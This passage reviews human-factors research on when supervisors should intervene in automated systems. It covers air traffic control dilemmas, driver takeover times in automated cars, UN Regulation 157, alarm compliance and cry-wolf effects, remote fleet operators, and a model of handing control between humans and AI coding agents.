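In the driver's example, the downside of intervening is the same early or late. Dekker and Woods found a harder version of the problem when they asked four air traffic controllers, a pilot and an airline dispatcher to try out the proposal to let aircraft choose their own routes. The participants studied mock handbook pages with the new rules, then met in front of a drawn radar picture to resolve incidents that the system might produce.

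In one incident, an aircraft signalled that its radio had failed while two streams of traffic were crossing. It had just reported starting a climb, and its altitude reporting was also in doubt, so nobody could establish its height. Controllers also disagreed about where it would go. One expected it to head for the nearest suitable airport, and another thought it would fly to the approach and circle there until its scheduled arrival.

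The group considered several interventions, each less drastic than the one before. Taking direct control of all incoming aircraft and spacing them five miles apart would overload the controller and waste airspace. If every crew had to announce its manoeuvres first, the controller would get too many messages to handle. If the controller took control of only the leading aircraft, those behind could still do something unexpected, and one controller thought this approach could make matters worse. A general warning would help little when nobody knew what the silent aircraft was going to do. Eventually, one controller asked whether they needed to intervene at all.

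Dekker and Woods identified three linked decisions: when to intervene, how many aircraft to include and how much authority to take from them. The practitioners did not agree on any of them. An early intervention has to be broad because it is not yet clear which aircraft are in danger, so it creates a lot of work, reduces airspace capacity and may annoy pilots who see no reason for it. A late intervention can cover fewer aircraft, but the controller then has time only to give detailed orders to those few, while others nearby still choose their own routes. Dekker and Woods called this a double bind because it is hard to justify an early intervention and to carry out a late one.

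The controller faces a high c at the start and a high h later. Intervening early and waiting may both be bad, but one still has the smaller expected loss. The choice is difficult because the controller must estimate how c and h will change while still working out what is happening.

The study was exploratory, and its six participants had no hard time limit. It shows that experienced people could disagree about what to do even with plenty of time, but it can't show how quickly their chances of recovery would have shrunk in real traffic. Dekker and Woods claimed that training and experience could not remove the dilemma, but they did not test this. The claim is plausible because training can't supply evidence that doesn't exist yet.

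Dekker and Woods also described how experience might mislead a controller. After a late intervention, the controller may feel that it was a close call and start to intervene earlier. Early interventions leave no evidence that they were needed, so the controller may gradually go back to intervening later, until the next close call. They based this on discussions with practitioners and did not track anyone's decisions over time.

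### Why automatic flags come too early or too late

A computer could monitor for trouble and alert the controller when, for example, traffic reaches a set density. Dekker and Woods argued that this only moves the decision about timing into the device. If the threshold is high, the controller takes over when the situation is already deteriorating. If it is low, the alert comes too early to mean much and doesn't account for what the controller knows about the circumstances. The alert also divides the work too sharply, because the machine handles everything before the threshold and the person handles everything after it.

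Dekker and Woods instead proposed a machine that continuously shows how hard it is working to keep things on target. The supervisor could then investigate the difficulty before deciding whether to intervene. A car built this way might show that it needed more and more steering to hold its lane in a crosswind, long before it reached its limit. They also wanted displays to show what could happen next, and suggested simpler ways of intervening. In one incident they discussed, controllers found it easier to tell aircraft in general where not to go than to direct each one.

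The goalkeeping results partly support their objection to thresholds. A fixed starting time was too early for some shots, and a fixed level of confidence was too late for others. But the most successful rule also used a threshold, on the difference in value between acting and waiting. The objection therefore applies mainly to alarms that compare one measurement, such as distance or traffic density, with a fixed limit. An alarm that accounted for the remaining chance of recovery might do better, though the designer would need a good estimate of h.

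### How people decide when to step in

People seem to adjust their timing for some relevant factors but not others. In *Decision making in a dynamic situation* (Kerstholt, 1994), 30 students watched a graph of a runner's fitness, which sometimes began to fall. The decline either came from a physical disorder that needed the right treatment or was temporary and would correct itself. The students could pay for information about symptoms before choosing a treatment, and they lost money if they chose a wrong treatment or let the runner collapse.

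When temporary dips were more common, students waited longer before acting. This adjustment was in the right direction, because a lower p makes a longer delay worthwhile. But as the share of temporary dips rose from 25% to 75%, the proportion of real disorders that ended in collapse rose from 10% to 31%. The students also took longer over each diagnosis and made worse use of the symptoms they had asked about. A sensible trade-off can't easily explain these last two effects, and Kerstholt suggested that frequent false alarms had left the students bored and less willing to make an effort.

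Students adjusted less well to the speed of the decline. The runner's fitness could fall from full to zero in 25, 12.5 or 8.3 seconds, but students waited for about the same fraction of the available time in each case. In the fastest decline, they took an average of 4.5 seconds to get from a symptom to a treatment, so they needed to begin within the first 46% of the time. In the slowest, they took 9.2 seconds and could have waited until 63% of the time had passed. Collapses rose from 10% in the slowest decline to 29% in the fastest. A driver who always waits until the cones look a certain size would make the same mistake, because that size leaves less time at a higher speed.

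Practice alone may not correct this. In a second report from the same year, Kerstholt found that training without instruction on how to approach the task did not lead people to the best strategy, though it did help them combine information under time pressure.

People supervising robots may also judge a trend instead of a single mistake. Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues (2026), in *Q-OIL*, recorded eight people supervising simulated robots on three manipulation tasks, and trained a separate program to estimate how promising each situation was. By these estimates, the robot's actions were about as good when people intervened as at other times, but interventions came when the robot had stopped making progress or begun to lose ground over the preceding steps. People's corrections were worse than both the trained program's actions and people's own demonstrations of the whole task, so intervening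 did not guarantee a good recovery.

Waiting for progress to stall is reasonable when a robot arm is fumbling with an object, since a few more seconds do little harm. It would be a poor rule for the driver approaching the cones, because a car that has failed to detect them won't stall before it reaches them.

### Experience and timing with a tunnel robot

Knowing the machine could help a supervisor judge how long to wait. In *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention*, Jiang, Sikka and colleagues (2026) examined this at CSIRO, Australia's national science agency. They asked 27 people to supervise a simulated tracked robot exploring tunnels by itself. Eleven were novices, eleven had some knowledge of AI and robotics, and five had substantial experience. Each person watched four recorded runs in which the robot met obstacles like a narrow passage, a dead end or a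 steep slope. Participants could intervene once per run by placing a waypoint, a point on the map for the robot to drive to.

The researchers designed a failure into each run and measured intervention times from the moment the robot had been stuck there for ten seconds. Novices intervened significantly earlier than intermediate and experienced users, who waited until closer to the designed failure, apparently because they expected the robot to solve some of its problems itself. One intermediate participant deliberately waited 10 to 20 seconds after the robot got stuck against a wall because it sometimes recovered in that time.

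This difference is less certain than the reported p-value of 0.006 suggests. Only five participants were experienced. The analysis also has 96 error degrees of freedom, which matches 108 runs divided into 12 combinations of tunnel and expertise. This suggests that Jiang and colleagues treated each person's four runs as if they came from four different people. A comparison between groups of people should have had 24 error degrees of freedom. If some people are consistently early and others consistently late, the analysis overstates the amount of independent evidence.

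The limit of one intervention may also have affected when people intervened. Someone who placed a waypoint at the first sign of trouble could not intervene again if a worse problem came up later, so waiting was more valuable than it would be on a real mission. The designed failure may not be the best moment to act. Redirecting the robot before it entered a dead end would count as early, although it could save more time than rescuing the robot afterwards.

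To test whether the interventions helped, Jiang and colleagues ran each simulation forward from the waypoint and measured the area the robot explored. They report that the robot explored significantly more with help from intermediate or experienced users than with help from novices or none at all. Help from novices did not significantly improve on the robot's performance alone (p = 0.13). In the third tunnel, the robot explored more alone than with human help. It got into serious difficulty there only late in the run, when it chose a tunnel it had already explored, and few participants noticed.

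These results do not show that waiting improved exploration. Jiang and colleagues compared explored area across levels of expertise, not across intervention times, and the groups also differed in what they told the robot to do. Experienced users pointed it away from the obstacle, while the others often sent it on a detour or back into the narrow passage. Better waypoints could explain the whole advantage. The statistics for area also have problems. The degrees of freedom imply that the robot operating alone contributed only one run per tunnel, and one printed sum of squares does not match the reported results, probably because of a misprint.

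Users' confidence did not reliably indicate who should intervene. Among the 19 people who rated their confidence, the average was 7.0 out of 10 for novices, 4.2 for intermediate users and 6.8 for experienced users.

### When the machine should get control back

A supervisor who decides to intervene must often also decide when to return control. Yan, Roze and colleagues (2026) model both decisions together in *When Should a Human Take Back Control?*. They study AI agents that write software and tested the model only in simulation, but its structure could also apply to a remote operator who takes over a robot for several minutes at a time.

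In the model, either a person directs the work with help from the AI, or the AI works alone. Errors come in clusters because each one raises the rate of further errors, an effect that fades with time. While in control, the person also chooses how much effort to spend on checking, which makes one error less likely to lead to another. The aim is to maximise the expected value of progress and final quality, minus penalties for operation, checking, instability and each change of control.

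The person doesn't choose an exact moment to switch. Instead, the model sets a switching rate, and a higher rate makes a change likely to come sooner. In the version that knows everything about the simulated project, the best rate is

(gain from switching − 0.20) / 0.30

with a minimum of 0 and a maximum of 4. The gain is the expected value of continuing under the other controller minus the expected value of continuing under the present one, and 0.20 is the fee for switching. If the person would do better by 0.5, the rate is 1, and the average wait for a takeover is one unit of time in a project that lasts eight. If the gain is below 0.20, control stays where it is.

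By the same formula, the AI regains control once its advantage exceeds the fee. When neither side's advantage is that large, whoever has control should keep it. This prevents control from passing back and forth after every small change in the estimates. In practice, the expected values are unknown, so Yan and colleagues trained a program to choose the switching rate from the project's quality and the history of errors. In an example run, the program made takeovers more likely after a cluster of errors. After a quiet period under human control, it reduced checking and made a return to the AI more likely.

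When the AI started in control, the trained program scored −93.6, compared with −98.1 for leaving the AI in control throughout. When the person started in control, the program scored −94.7, compared with −96.0 for permanent human control. A version of the program that knew how many errors had occurred, but not when, scored −95.0 from the AI start, which was still better than leaving the AI in control, and −97.2 from the human start, which was worse than permanent human control.

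The amount of human control depended heavily on how strongly errors led to further errors. When the AI started in control, the person was in charge 0.9% of the time with this effect at half its normal strength, 46.4% at normal strength and 73.6% at one and a half times normal. A larger penalty for human work reduced the person's share. A larger penalty for switching made whichever controller was in charge more likely to stay in charge.

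Yan and colleagues found some evidence of clustered errors in records of real AI agents, where the history of errors improved predictions of later ones. This doesn't show how a car's errors cluster, although a car confused by one set of temporary lane markings may well be confused by the next. The simulation also assumed that checking reduces later errors, so its results aren't evidence for that effect.

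Two other assumptions in the model matter more for vehicles. The first is that the supervisor sees every error as soon as it happens, which rules out silent failures. Yan and colleagues expect that delays in detection would let errors accumulate before a takeover and could make continuous supervision more valuable. The second is that the person is fully effective as soon as they take over, apart from the switching penalty. The model is meant for sustained supervision, and Yan and colleagues exclude emergencies that need an immediate override. A driver who has just looked up from a phone needs time to see the road and regain control of the car, and h may be at its highest during those first few seconds.

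## How long people need to take back control

Suppose the car approaching the cones has a Level 3 system, and it issues a takeover request 300 metres before them, while the driver is reading a message on her phone. At 110 km/h, she will reach the cones in about ten seconds. Taking hold of the steering wheel is one of the easier things she has to do in that time.

### The stages of a takeover

The driver has to notice the request to take over, look up at the road, put her phone down and move her hands and feet to the controls. To understand the scene, she has to see that her lane is closed and check whether a lorry is alongside. Then she has to choose between braking and changing lanes, carry out the manoeuvre and steady the car. Some stages overlap, since she can reach for the wheel while still searching the road.

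Drivers usually get their hands and feet ready in time. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026), a review of 100 articles, cites two in which the time people took to get physically ready hardly changed between situations. *Highly automated driving* (Schnebelen, Mars and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which a harder secondary task made drivers' takeovers worse without delaying them in getting their hands ready. A sensor in the steering wheel could therefore confirm that a driver is holding it before she knows whether the next lane is free.

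Takeover time runs from the request to the start of manual control, but researchers disagree about when manual control starts. Some count it from when the driver touches the wheel or presses a button. Liang and colleagues count it from the first conscious input, which researchers usually take to be a steering angle above two degrees or a brake pedal more than 10% of the way down. This is a better measure than touch, but it would also count a startled jerk of the wheel. Both definitions would also count drivers who press the brake and then do nothing else to prevent a collision, as some did in an earlier study described in *Post-Takeover Proficiency in Conditionally Automated Driving* (Gruden, Tomažič and Jakus, 2024).

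### Measured takeover times

*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) is the usual benchmark. It is a meta-analysis of 129 studies, nearly all of them in simulators, and covers 520 takeover times, each the mean or median for a group of drivers in one experimental condition. These times averaged 2.72 seconds and ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds.

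The range of times reflects the tasks' deadlines and instructions as well as people's abilities. In the slowest condition, drivers had a 60-second countdown, so they had no reason to hurry. In one of the fastest, they braked for a bright red stop sign after an average of 0.87 seconds.

Drivers may take back control faster in real cars than in simulators. Liang and colleagues calculated an average of 1.14 seconds from 1,143 takeovers reported by four vehicle manufacturers, whose individual averages ranged from 0.83 to 3.10 seconds. But the drivers and situations also differed from those in the simulator studies, so the gap doesn't measure how much simulators slow people down. Bazilinskyy, Heikoop and colleagues, in *How should drivers' use of Automated Lane Keeping Systems (ALKS) be assessed?*, cite other on-road work in which people responded faster than in simulators and got faster over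 several rides.

Zhang and colleagues looked for the causes of slow takeovers by comparing pairs of conditions within the same study, correlating conditions with takeover times across studies, and combining both kinds of evidence in one statistical model. In all three analyses, drivers took over faster when the situation was urgent, when they had already met a takeover in the experiment, and when they could hear or feel the request. Drivers were slower when holding a device or doing a visual task. Age had no consistent effect on takeover time.

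Liang and colleagues list 23 factors that affect takeover time, and divide them into the demands of the situation, such as traffic, and the capability of the driver. In one simulator experiment they summarise, young drivers with nothing else to do took 2.58 seconds to take back control in light traffic and 3.52 seconds in heavy traffic. A phone conversation added less than 0.4 seconds at any traffic density. Older drivers were about as fast as young ones in that experiment, but in another, in which everyone had been reading, older drivers took 4.33 seconds and young drivers took 3.61.

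Takeover time also doesn't reflect some influences that matter for safety. The review *Simulating automated vehicle take-overs* found that the time budget, previous takeovers, silent failures and handheld tasks significantly affected how soon people took over. It lists more influences on how well they then controlled the car, including trust, fatigue and alcohol, so a drunk driver could take over on time and still drive badly.

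### Why a short time budget gives faster but worse takeovers

The time budget is the time between the request to take over and when the car would reach the hazard. People respond faster when the budget is short. Zhang and colleagues summarise an earlier review by Eriksson and Stanton, which gives the average takeover time for the four most common budgets. The last column is the budget minus the average takeover time.

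| Time budget | Mean takeover time | Time left for the manoeuvre |
|---|---|---|
| 3 s | 1.14 s | 1.86 s |
| 4 s | 2.05 s | 1.95 s |
| 6 s | 2.69 s | 3.31 s |
| 7 s | 3.04 s | 3.96 s |

When drivers had seven seconds to take over instead of three, they used, on average, almost half of the extra time before acting. These averages come from different studies, but some single experiments show the same pattern. In one by Gold and colleagues, drivers took 2.10 seconds to act when they had five seconds and 2.89 when they had seven. Huang and Pitts, however, found that drivers' times differed by only 0.04 seconds between budgets of four and seven seconds.

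Takeover time depends partly on when the driver chooses to act. A driver with seven seconds can check her mirror before she steers, but with three seconds she may have to brake or swerve before she knows whether another vehicle is nearby. Liang and colleagues report that short time budgets tend to produce overreactions and poor control, while longer ones tend to bring steadier driving and fewer accidents. Response speed alone is therefore a poor measure of a warning system, because later warnings can produce faster but worse responses.

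Extra time seems to help less and less. Liang and colleagues propose that the outcome follows an inverted U, improving as the budget grows beyond the time the driver needs and then slowly declining. They suggest that a car should predict the driver's takeover time and add a buffer:

time budget = predicted takeover time + buffer

If a driver using a phone is likely to need four seconds to take back control and the manoeuvre requires a five-second buffer, the car should issue the takeover request nine seconds before the hazard.

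The rising half of the curve has good support, but the falling half is mostly conjecture. Very early requests can seem like false alarms, and they waste time the car could have spent driving. But when Wan and Wu tested time budgets of up to 60 seconds, they mainly found that longer budgets eventually stopped improving safety much, and they judged ten seconds acceptable. Older people in another study preferred 45 seconds to 15. Liang and colleagues drew the curve from such findings without measuring it, and recommend experiments to test it.

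One estimate of the best buffer, an average of 6.0 seconds, is uncertain. It was calculated by subtracting takeover times from the time budgets that researchers had recommended, and it is more than twice the average takeover time of 2.65 seconds. But in eight of the eleven studies listed, the recommended budget was at least as long as the longest one tested, so the average depends on which budgets the researchers tested. An experiment that tested buffers directly found that four seconds was the shortest that kept collisions below a preset rate.

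How much time a driver should get to take over also depends on speed. Tanshi and Söffker found that seven seconds was too long at 80 km/h but suitable between 100 and 130 km/h.

### Slow drivers and misleading averages

A time budget that suits the average driver can be too short for many others. Takeover times are skewed to the right, with most people responding fairly quickly and a few taking much longer. Martens and Zhang (2020), in *Transition from automated to manual driving*, point out that the published means don't show these slow responses and that collisions are outliers in the distribution.

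Zhang and colleagues found an average takeover time of 2.72 seconds, and their means were typically 1.123 times as large as their medians. If takeover times follow a lognormal distribution, so that their logarithms form a bell curve, these figures imply a standard deviation of 0.48 on the logarithmic scale, or about 1.4 seconds. Half the drivers would then respond within 2.42 seconds, but one in twenty would take more than 5.3 seconds and one in a hundred more than 7.4.

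The table applies this to several budgets. The last column assumes a driver needs four seconds after taking over to get around the hazard.

| Time budget | Drivers who have not yet acted at the hazard | Drivers with less than 4 s left |
|---|---|---|
| 5 s | 6.6% | 97% |
| 7 s | 1.4% | 33% |
| 10 s | 0.16% | 3% |
| 15 s | 0.01% | 0.1% |

Seven seconds of warning is more than twice the average takeover time, but a third of drivers would still have too little time for the manoeuvre. If a fleet issued a million takeover requests a year with this much warning, about 14,000 drivers would reach the hazard before taking any action. A designer who assumed a normal distribution with the same mean and standard deviation would expect only about 1,000.

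These percentages are illustrative. Real drivers hurry when time is short, so the figures for five seconds are probably too pessimistic. The figures for long time budgets could be too optimistic, because they depend on the slowest responses, and experiments with a few dozen alert volunteers provide almost no data on those. The distribution also doesn't cover drivers who have fallen asleep.

Zhang and colleagues also found that the mean and standard deviation of takeover times rise together. Anything that slows the average driver therefore tends to slow the slowest drivers by more. If playing a handheld game raised the mean in the example from 2.72 to 4 seconds and the distribution kept the same shape, the slowest 1% would take more than 10.9 seconds, rather than more than 7.4.

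### Warnings half a second before the car leaves its lane

Current Level 2 cars can give drivers far less warning than any of these time budgets. In *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025) tested two such cars on a closed track in China. The cars drove into right-hand bends with radii of 250 and 500 metres at speeds between 60 and 120 km/h, and towards stationary obstacles at 60 or 100 km/h. Two experienced drivers supervised, and the researchers ran each test three times.

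Neither car issued a takeover request in any test. When a car began to drift out of its lane in a bend, the only signal was a lane-departure warning. The warning sounded an average of 0.56 seconds before one car left the lane, and 0.47 seconds before the other did in the one test where it drifted out. The lane-keeping function switched off as soon as the warning sounded. Under the distribution above, only about one in 800 drivers who relied on the warning would respond within 0.56 seconds, though a Level 2 driver should already be watching and may well notice the drift first.

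In the obstacle tests, neither car detected a traffic cone at 60 km/h, and both also missed a cardboard box and an overturned vehicle. The supervising drivers had to take over without a warning.

One of the accidents behind these tests shows that a quick response may not prevent a crash. A car entered a motorway exit ramp at 111 km/h, and its automatic steering switched off without warning 2.4 seconds before the crash. The driver began to brake and steer 1.65 seconds later, well under the average takeover time in the meta-analysis, but the car still hit the guardrail at 87 km/h.

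Li and colleagues conclude that drivers need at least 4.12 seconds for a takeover that involves braking and 1.87 seconds for one that involves steering, but neither figure is a safe minimum. For braking, they added the meta-analysis's average of 2.72 seconds to 1.40 seconds, the average time to collision when their own drivers took over from cars that had missed an obstacle. About 40% of drivers in the example distribution are slower than the 2.72-second average. The 1.40 seconds partly reflects the test rules, which required drivers to wait until a collision was no more than two seconds away. For steering, Li and colleagues added the same 1.40 seconds to 0.47 seconds, which is how late one car warned its driver and is unrelated to how fast a person can respond.

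### Steadying the car

After the driver has begun to steer, the car may weave or slow down for several seconds. Gruden and colleagues measured how the car stabilised in 704 takeovers by 58 people in a moving-base simulator. Participants played a puzzle game on a phone while the car drove through a town. The car requested a takeover five seconds before automated driving became unavailable, for example before a complicated junction or a school.

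Gruden and colleagues divided the period after each takeover into short windows and treated a measure as stable once its value no longer differed significantly from those in later windows. Drivers' eyes settled on the road after about two seconds. Steering took about eight seconds to settle, and speed took eight to ten. Heart rate took at least ten seconds, and skin conductance, a sign of arousal, had not settled when the measurements ended. A driver who met another hazard during this period would still be affected by the previous one.

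With an average response time, the driver approaching the cones would travel 83 of her 300 metres before responding. If her steering then took eight seconds to settle, she would reach the cones while it was still unsteady. She could still avoid them by braking in a straight line, which doesn't require perfectly steady steering. Changing lanes beside a lorry would leave less room for steering errors.

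These times depend on the method. Gruden and colleagues compared each window only with later ones, so their results don't show when people were driving as well as they normally do by hand. The takeovers also included changing lanes and parking, so some of the steering may have been necessary. Times were longer in other studies. In three experiments by Kim and colleagues, drivers said "stable" when they felt in full control, which took an average of 11.5, 22.7 and 28.7 seconds. Bazilinskyy and colleagues cite an on-road study in which drivers took at least 15 seconds to start watching the road ahead as much as they do in manual driving. In another experiment, about a quarter of drivers kept their lane poorly for more than five minutes.

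### Responding in time and still crashing

Schnebelen and colleagues designed a test in which the difficult part was understanding the scene. Participants read a text on a side screen while their simulated car followed another at 110 km/h. Two seconds after the text stopped, the car ahead moved over to reveal a stationary vehicle, and the automation requested a takeover with eight seconds left. Two faster cars were approaching in the left lane. The first entered the driver's blind spot three seconds after the request, so the driver had about five seconds from the end of the text to see it in the mirror.

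Of the 113 drivers in the analysis, 50 crashed, mostly into that first car. The analysis left out people who didn't respond to the request, so all 50 had taken over before crashing. Among the 63 who avoided a crash, 41 stopped or slowed sharply and let both cars pass, while 22 merged between them. Successful drivers also remembered the surrounding traffic a little better. The 44% crash rate is a poor guide to ordinary roads, because the researchers chose a scenario that had split drivers almost evenly in an earlier study.

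The participants also took tests of memory, attention and coordination. Spatial working memory, the ability to hold a sequence of locations in mind, was the strongest positive predictor of success. In the statistical model, a score one standard deviation higher raised the odds of avoiding a crash by 56%, which would raise an average driver's chance of success from about 56% to 66%. Good hand-eye coordination and high annual mileage also helped. People who were better at suppressing distractions and stopping a planned response did worse, perhaps because they had shut out the road while they read.

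The evidence that memory helps is tentative, though it is plausible that it would help a driver who has five seconds to register several moving cars. The model classified 71% of drivers correctly, compared with 56% if it had predicted success for everyone. Schnebelen and colleagues chose its five measures from 32,767 possible combinations, which tends to make a model look better than it is. Their check against chance did not account for this, because it shuffled the five chosen measures without repeating the selection. The difference in memory scores between the two groups would also not have been significant after correcting for the number of tests. A carmaker could not use such tests to decide who can safely supervise a car.

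### The transition demand and the minimal-risk manoeuvre

UN Regulation No. 157 sets rules for Level 3 systems that keep a car in its lane on motorway-type roads. The regulation's term for a takeover request is "transition demand". The original version, which took effect in 2021, limited these systems to 60 km/h. An amended version, UNECE's *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023), raised the limit to 130 km/h. Bazilinskyy and colleagues note, however, that the higher speeds are only for cars that can change lanes during an emergency stop.

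Under the UNECE regulation as adopted in 2020, the car must start a minimal-risk manoeuvre if the driver doesn't respond to a transition demand. It must normally wait at least ten seconds after the demand begins, but can start at once if there is a severe failure. In the simplest version, the car slows to a stop in its lane with its hazard lights on. The amended rules also provide for moving to another lane, which could get the car out of the traffic. To help the driver respond, UNECE requires the car to suspend whatever she was watching on its built-in screens as soon as the demand begins, though this wouldn't interrupt a phone in her hand.

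Ten seconds is longer than most of the time budgets in the experiments, and in the example distribution all but 0.16% of drivers would have begun to act by then. It is shorter than the average takeover time plus the eight to ten seconds that Gruden and colleagues' drivers took to settle. When the ten seconds end, the car starts to stop itself and has not necessarily reached a hazard, so this isn't strictly a time budget.

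To give the driver the full ten seconds and still stop in time, the car has to recognise the problem from far away. At 130 km/h it needs 524 metres, 361 to cover the ten seconds and another 163 to brake at a moderate 4 metres per second squared. At 110 km/h it needs 422 metres, so a car that first detected the cones at 300 metres could not hold its speed for ten seconds and then stop before them. It would have to brake or change lanes by itself while the driver was still getting ready. At the original limit of 60 km/h, about 200 metres would be enough.

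The minimal-risk manoeuvre mainly protects people who respond very slowly or not at all. It stops the car when it would otherwise probably crash, though a stationary car can still be dangerous on a motorway. It does much less for a driver who takes the wheel after two seconds without having seen the hazard, because the automation hands over control before she is ready.

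## Alarms, requests for help and the supervision of several machines

When a machine prompts its supervisor, the supervisor no longer has to detect the failure alone, but has to judge how far to trust the prompt. A driver whose car has issued a dozen needless takeover requests may well ignore the next one, even if it gives ten seconds of warning. A driver who expects warnings may also take the absence of one as a sign that all is well.

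### Compliance and reliance

Compliance means acting on an alarm when it sounds, and reliance means doing nothing while it is silent. Compliance should depend on the share of alarms that are true, and reliance on the share of silent periods in which nothing is wrong.

Suppose a car's hazard alarm often sounds for parked vehicles that pose no threat. Its driver learns that most alarms are false and starts to respond late or not at all. The false alarms have reduced her compliance, but she may still read her phone while the alarm is silent because it has never missed a hazard. Another car's alarm has twice failed to sound as the car approached a closed lane. These missed alarms have reduced its driver's reliance, so he now watches the road all the time, but he still brakes whenever the alarm sounds.

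Meyer proposed in 2004 that the two effects are largely independent. *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms* (Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek, 2014) cites several studies that support him and several that do not. In the studies that do not, false alarms also reduced reliance, perhaps because people concluded that the whole device was poor.

Like any other sign of failure, an alarm is less likely to be correct when failures are rare. Manzey and colleagues used a simulated alarm that sounded on 80% of occasions with a fault and 40% of occasions without one. When about 5% of occasions involved a fault, only 10% of alarms were correct, but 98% of silences were. When 82% did, 90% of alarms were correct, but only 41% of silences were.

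### The cry-wolf experiments

The cry-wolf effect is the tendency to respond slowly to alarms, or ignore them, after many false ones. In an experiment by Getty and colleagues, people responded quickly when at least 39% of alarms were true and much more slowly when only 25% were. Manzey and colleagues ran four experiments on when people ignore alarms altogether.

The participants were students who controlled quality in a simulated chemical plant while also ordering supplies, which required mental arithmetic. Containers passed a checkpoint, and a red light marked each one that the alarm system judged faulty. Participants had five seconds to send a container for reworking or let it pass. Depending on the group, 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the alarms were correct. Everyone practised on 100 containers and was then shown exactly how reliable the alarms were.

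| Experiment | Participants | Could they check an alarm? | Other tasks | Response when 10% of alarms were true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 56 | No | One | Ignored about 84% by the second half |
| 2 | 80 | Yes, in about 8 seconds | One | Checked almost all |
| 3 | 60 | Yes, in about 14 seconds | One | Checked most |
| 4 | 60 | Yes | Two | Checked fewer, and 3 of 12 people ignored over 90% |

When participants could not check whether an alarm was true, 35 of them had alarms that were true half the time or less. Sixteen of these ignored more than nine alarms in ten, three acted on nearly all of them, and the other 16 acted on some and ignored the rest. Acting on only some alarms makes little sense when nothing distinguishes a true alarm from a false one. If 30% of alarms are true, a person who acts on a random 30% of them will be right 58% of the time, while one who ignores them all will be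 right 70% of the time.

Ignoring alarms was sensible in this experiment because participants gained two points for a correct decision and lost two for either kind of error. With equal penalties, the threshold for acting is 0.5. Penalties on the road are far from equal, and the driver approaching the cones, whose threshold is about 0.020, should respond to an alarm even if only one in ten is true. It would therefore be a serious mistake to learn to ignore poor alarms in low-stakes settings and carry that habit into a car.

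When participants could check the alarms, the cry-wolf effect almost disappeared. Even when 90% of alarms were false, no participant in the second experiment ignored more than nine in ten. People made the right decision on 98% of these alarms. When 70% of alarms were true, they made the right decision on 82%, because they often accepted alarms without checking. They seemed willing to run a 10% risk of reworking a good container but not a 10% risk of passing a bad one, although the penalties for both errors were the same.

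Checking took time from the other task. Among people whose alarms were true half the time or less, the average number of orders fell from 74.7 in the first experiment to 60.5 in the second. When only 10% of alarms were true, a check improved the expected score by 0.4 points but took eight seconds, enough time to earn a little over one point from orders at the first experiment's pace. These participants therefore checked too much by the experiment's scoring, although the same caution would be right in a real plant where a missed fault could cause an explosion.

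Making the check take nearly twice as long reduced checking only slightly. Adding a third task had a bigger effect, and some people began to ignore the worst alarms again. A designer who wants supervisors to take alarms seriously should therefore give them an easy way to check and enough spare time to do it. A driver can check a warning about cones by looking up, but a remote operator who is busy with another vehicle may not have the view or the time to check.

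Participants' reliance mostly followed the share of silences that were correct, which fits Meyer's proposal. But the experiments were a weak test of it. Manzey and colleagues varied how common faults were, so the groups with the most false alarms also had the highest share of correct silences. This could have hidden any damage that false alarms did to reliance.

When nobody can check an alarm and a missed failure would be disastrous, they recommend a binding rule to act on every alarm, like the one airline pilots already follow for climb or descend commands from their collision-avoidance system. If more than half of the alarms are true, they suggest automating the response, since people would act on nearly all of them anyway.

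False alarms can also slow down people who do respond. In *Fault management in supervisory control*, Kerstholt and Passenier had 39 maritime students supervise a simulated ship on which several disturbances could happen at once, some of them false alarms. The false alarms changed how often the students looked at each subsystem and made them take longer to solve problems. The students also tended to finish with one disturbance before turning to the next, as people did in Kerstholt's earlier work on cognitive lockup, so every false alarm could delay the response to a real fault elsewhere.

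In a second experiment, 30 students received help with diagnosis. One tool gave advice only after students entered the symptoms, and the other gave the correct action immediately. The advice was the same, but students who received it immediately took more wrong actions. Those who entered the symptoms also solved problems in a more structured way after the tool was gone. Entering the symptoms may have made them look at the evidence, which would explain both results.

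### When an expected alert does not appear

Bogg and Birrell (2026), in *Do Not Adjust Your Set!*, found that removing an alert made supervisors intervene more often, whether or not the vehicle needed help.

The 24 participants acted as remote operators, watching three, five, seven or nine automated vehicles on one large screen. The vehicles were shown in video recordings, and each trial lasted 15 minutes. Participants had to notice when a vehicle was stuck and assign it to a second operator, who would deal with it. A timer showed how long each vehicle had been stationary, and a text message gave its reason for stopping. The border around each video was green while the vehicle moved, amber after it had stood still for ten seconds, and red when the vehicle's system could not determine whether it would be able to move again.

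In each trial, the researchers left out the amber alert during one vehicle's last event, even though the vehicle stood still for much longer than ten seconds. Half of these events were meant to prompt a call for help, and half were harmless stops, such as picking up a passenger. Participants intervened significantly more often in both kinds of event when the alert was missing.

Bogg and Birrell think that silence put operators under pressure to act, because a stationary vehicle holds the operator's attention as an unfinished task and people tend to prefer doing something to waiting. In their account, an amber border relieved this pressure by suggesting that the vehicle was aware of its situation. Other results fit this account. The longer a vehicle stood still, the more likely participants were to intervene (r = 0.83), and passenger stops, which lasted 45 seconds on average, produced 54%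 of all unnecessary interventions.

This explanation was proposed after the results were known, and the experiment did not measure pressure. A simpler explanation is that participants had learned what the colours meant. Amber meant "stopped, but probably temporarily", which was a reason to wait. A green border on a stationary vehicle contradicted the display's rules, so an operator could reasonably suspect a fault. The missing alert also always came in a vehicle's last event, when participants may have been less patient.

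On either explanation, an alert can reassure as well as warn, so removing it also removes that reassurance. The text messages had an even stronger influence. Participants intervened 92% of the time when a message requested help and held back 94% of the time when it did not. Bogg and Birrell recommend that a vehicle confirm when it is performing as expected and give no message when it is unsure. This could work well for passenger stops, but a vehicle that has not detected its own failure would keep sending reassuring messages.

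### When a robot should ask for help

A robot can ask for help when its own probability of failure, p, exceeds the supervisor's threshold, c / (L(1 − h)). Here c is the loss from interrupting the person.

Suppose a delivery robot reaches a high kerb. Tipping over would cost 50, a minute of an idle operator's time costs 2, and the operator fails to get a robot over the kerb one time in ten. The robot should ask for help if p, the probability that it would tip over without help, is above 2/45, or about 0.04. If the operator would have to leave another robot in difficulty, the interruption might cost 10, which would raise the threshold to about 0.22.

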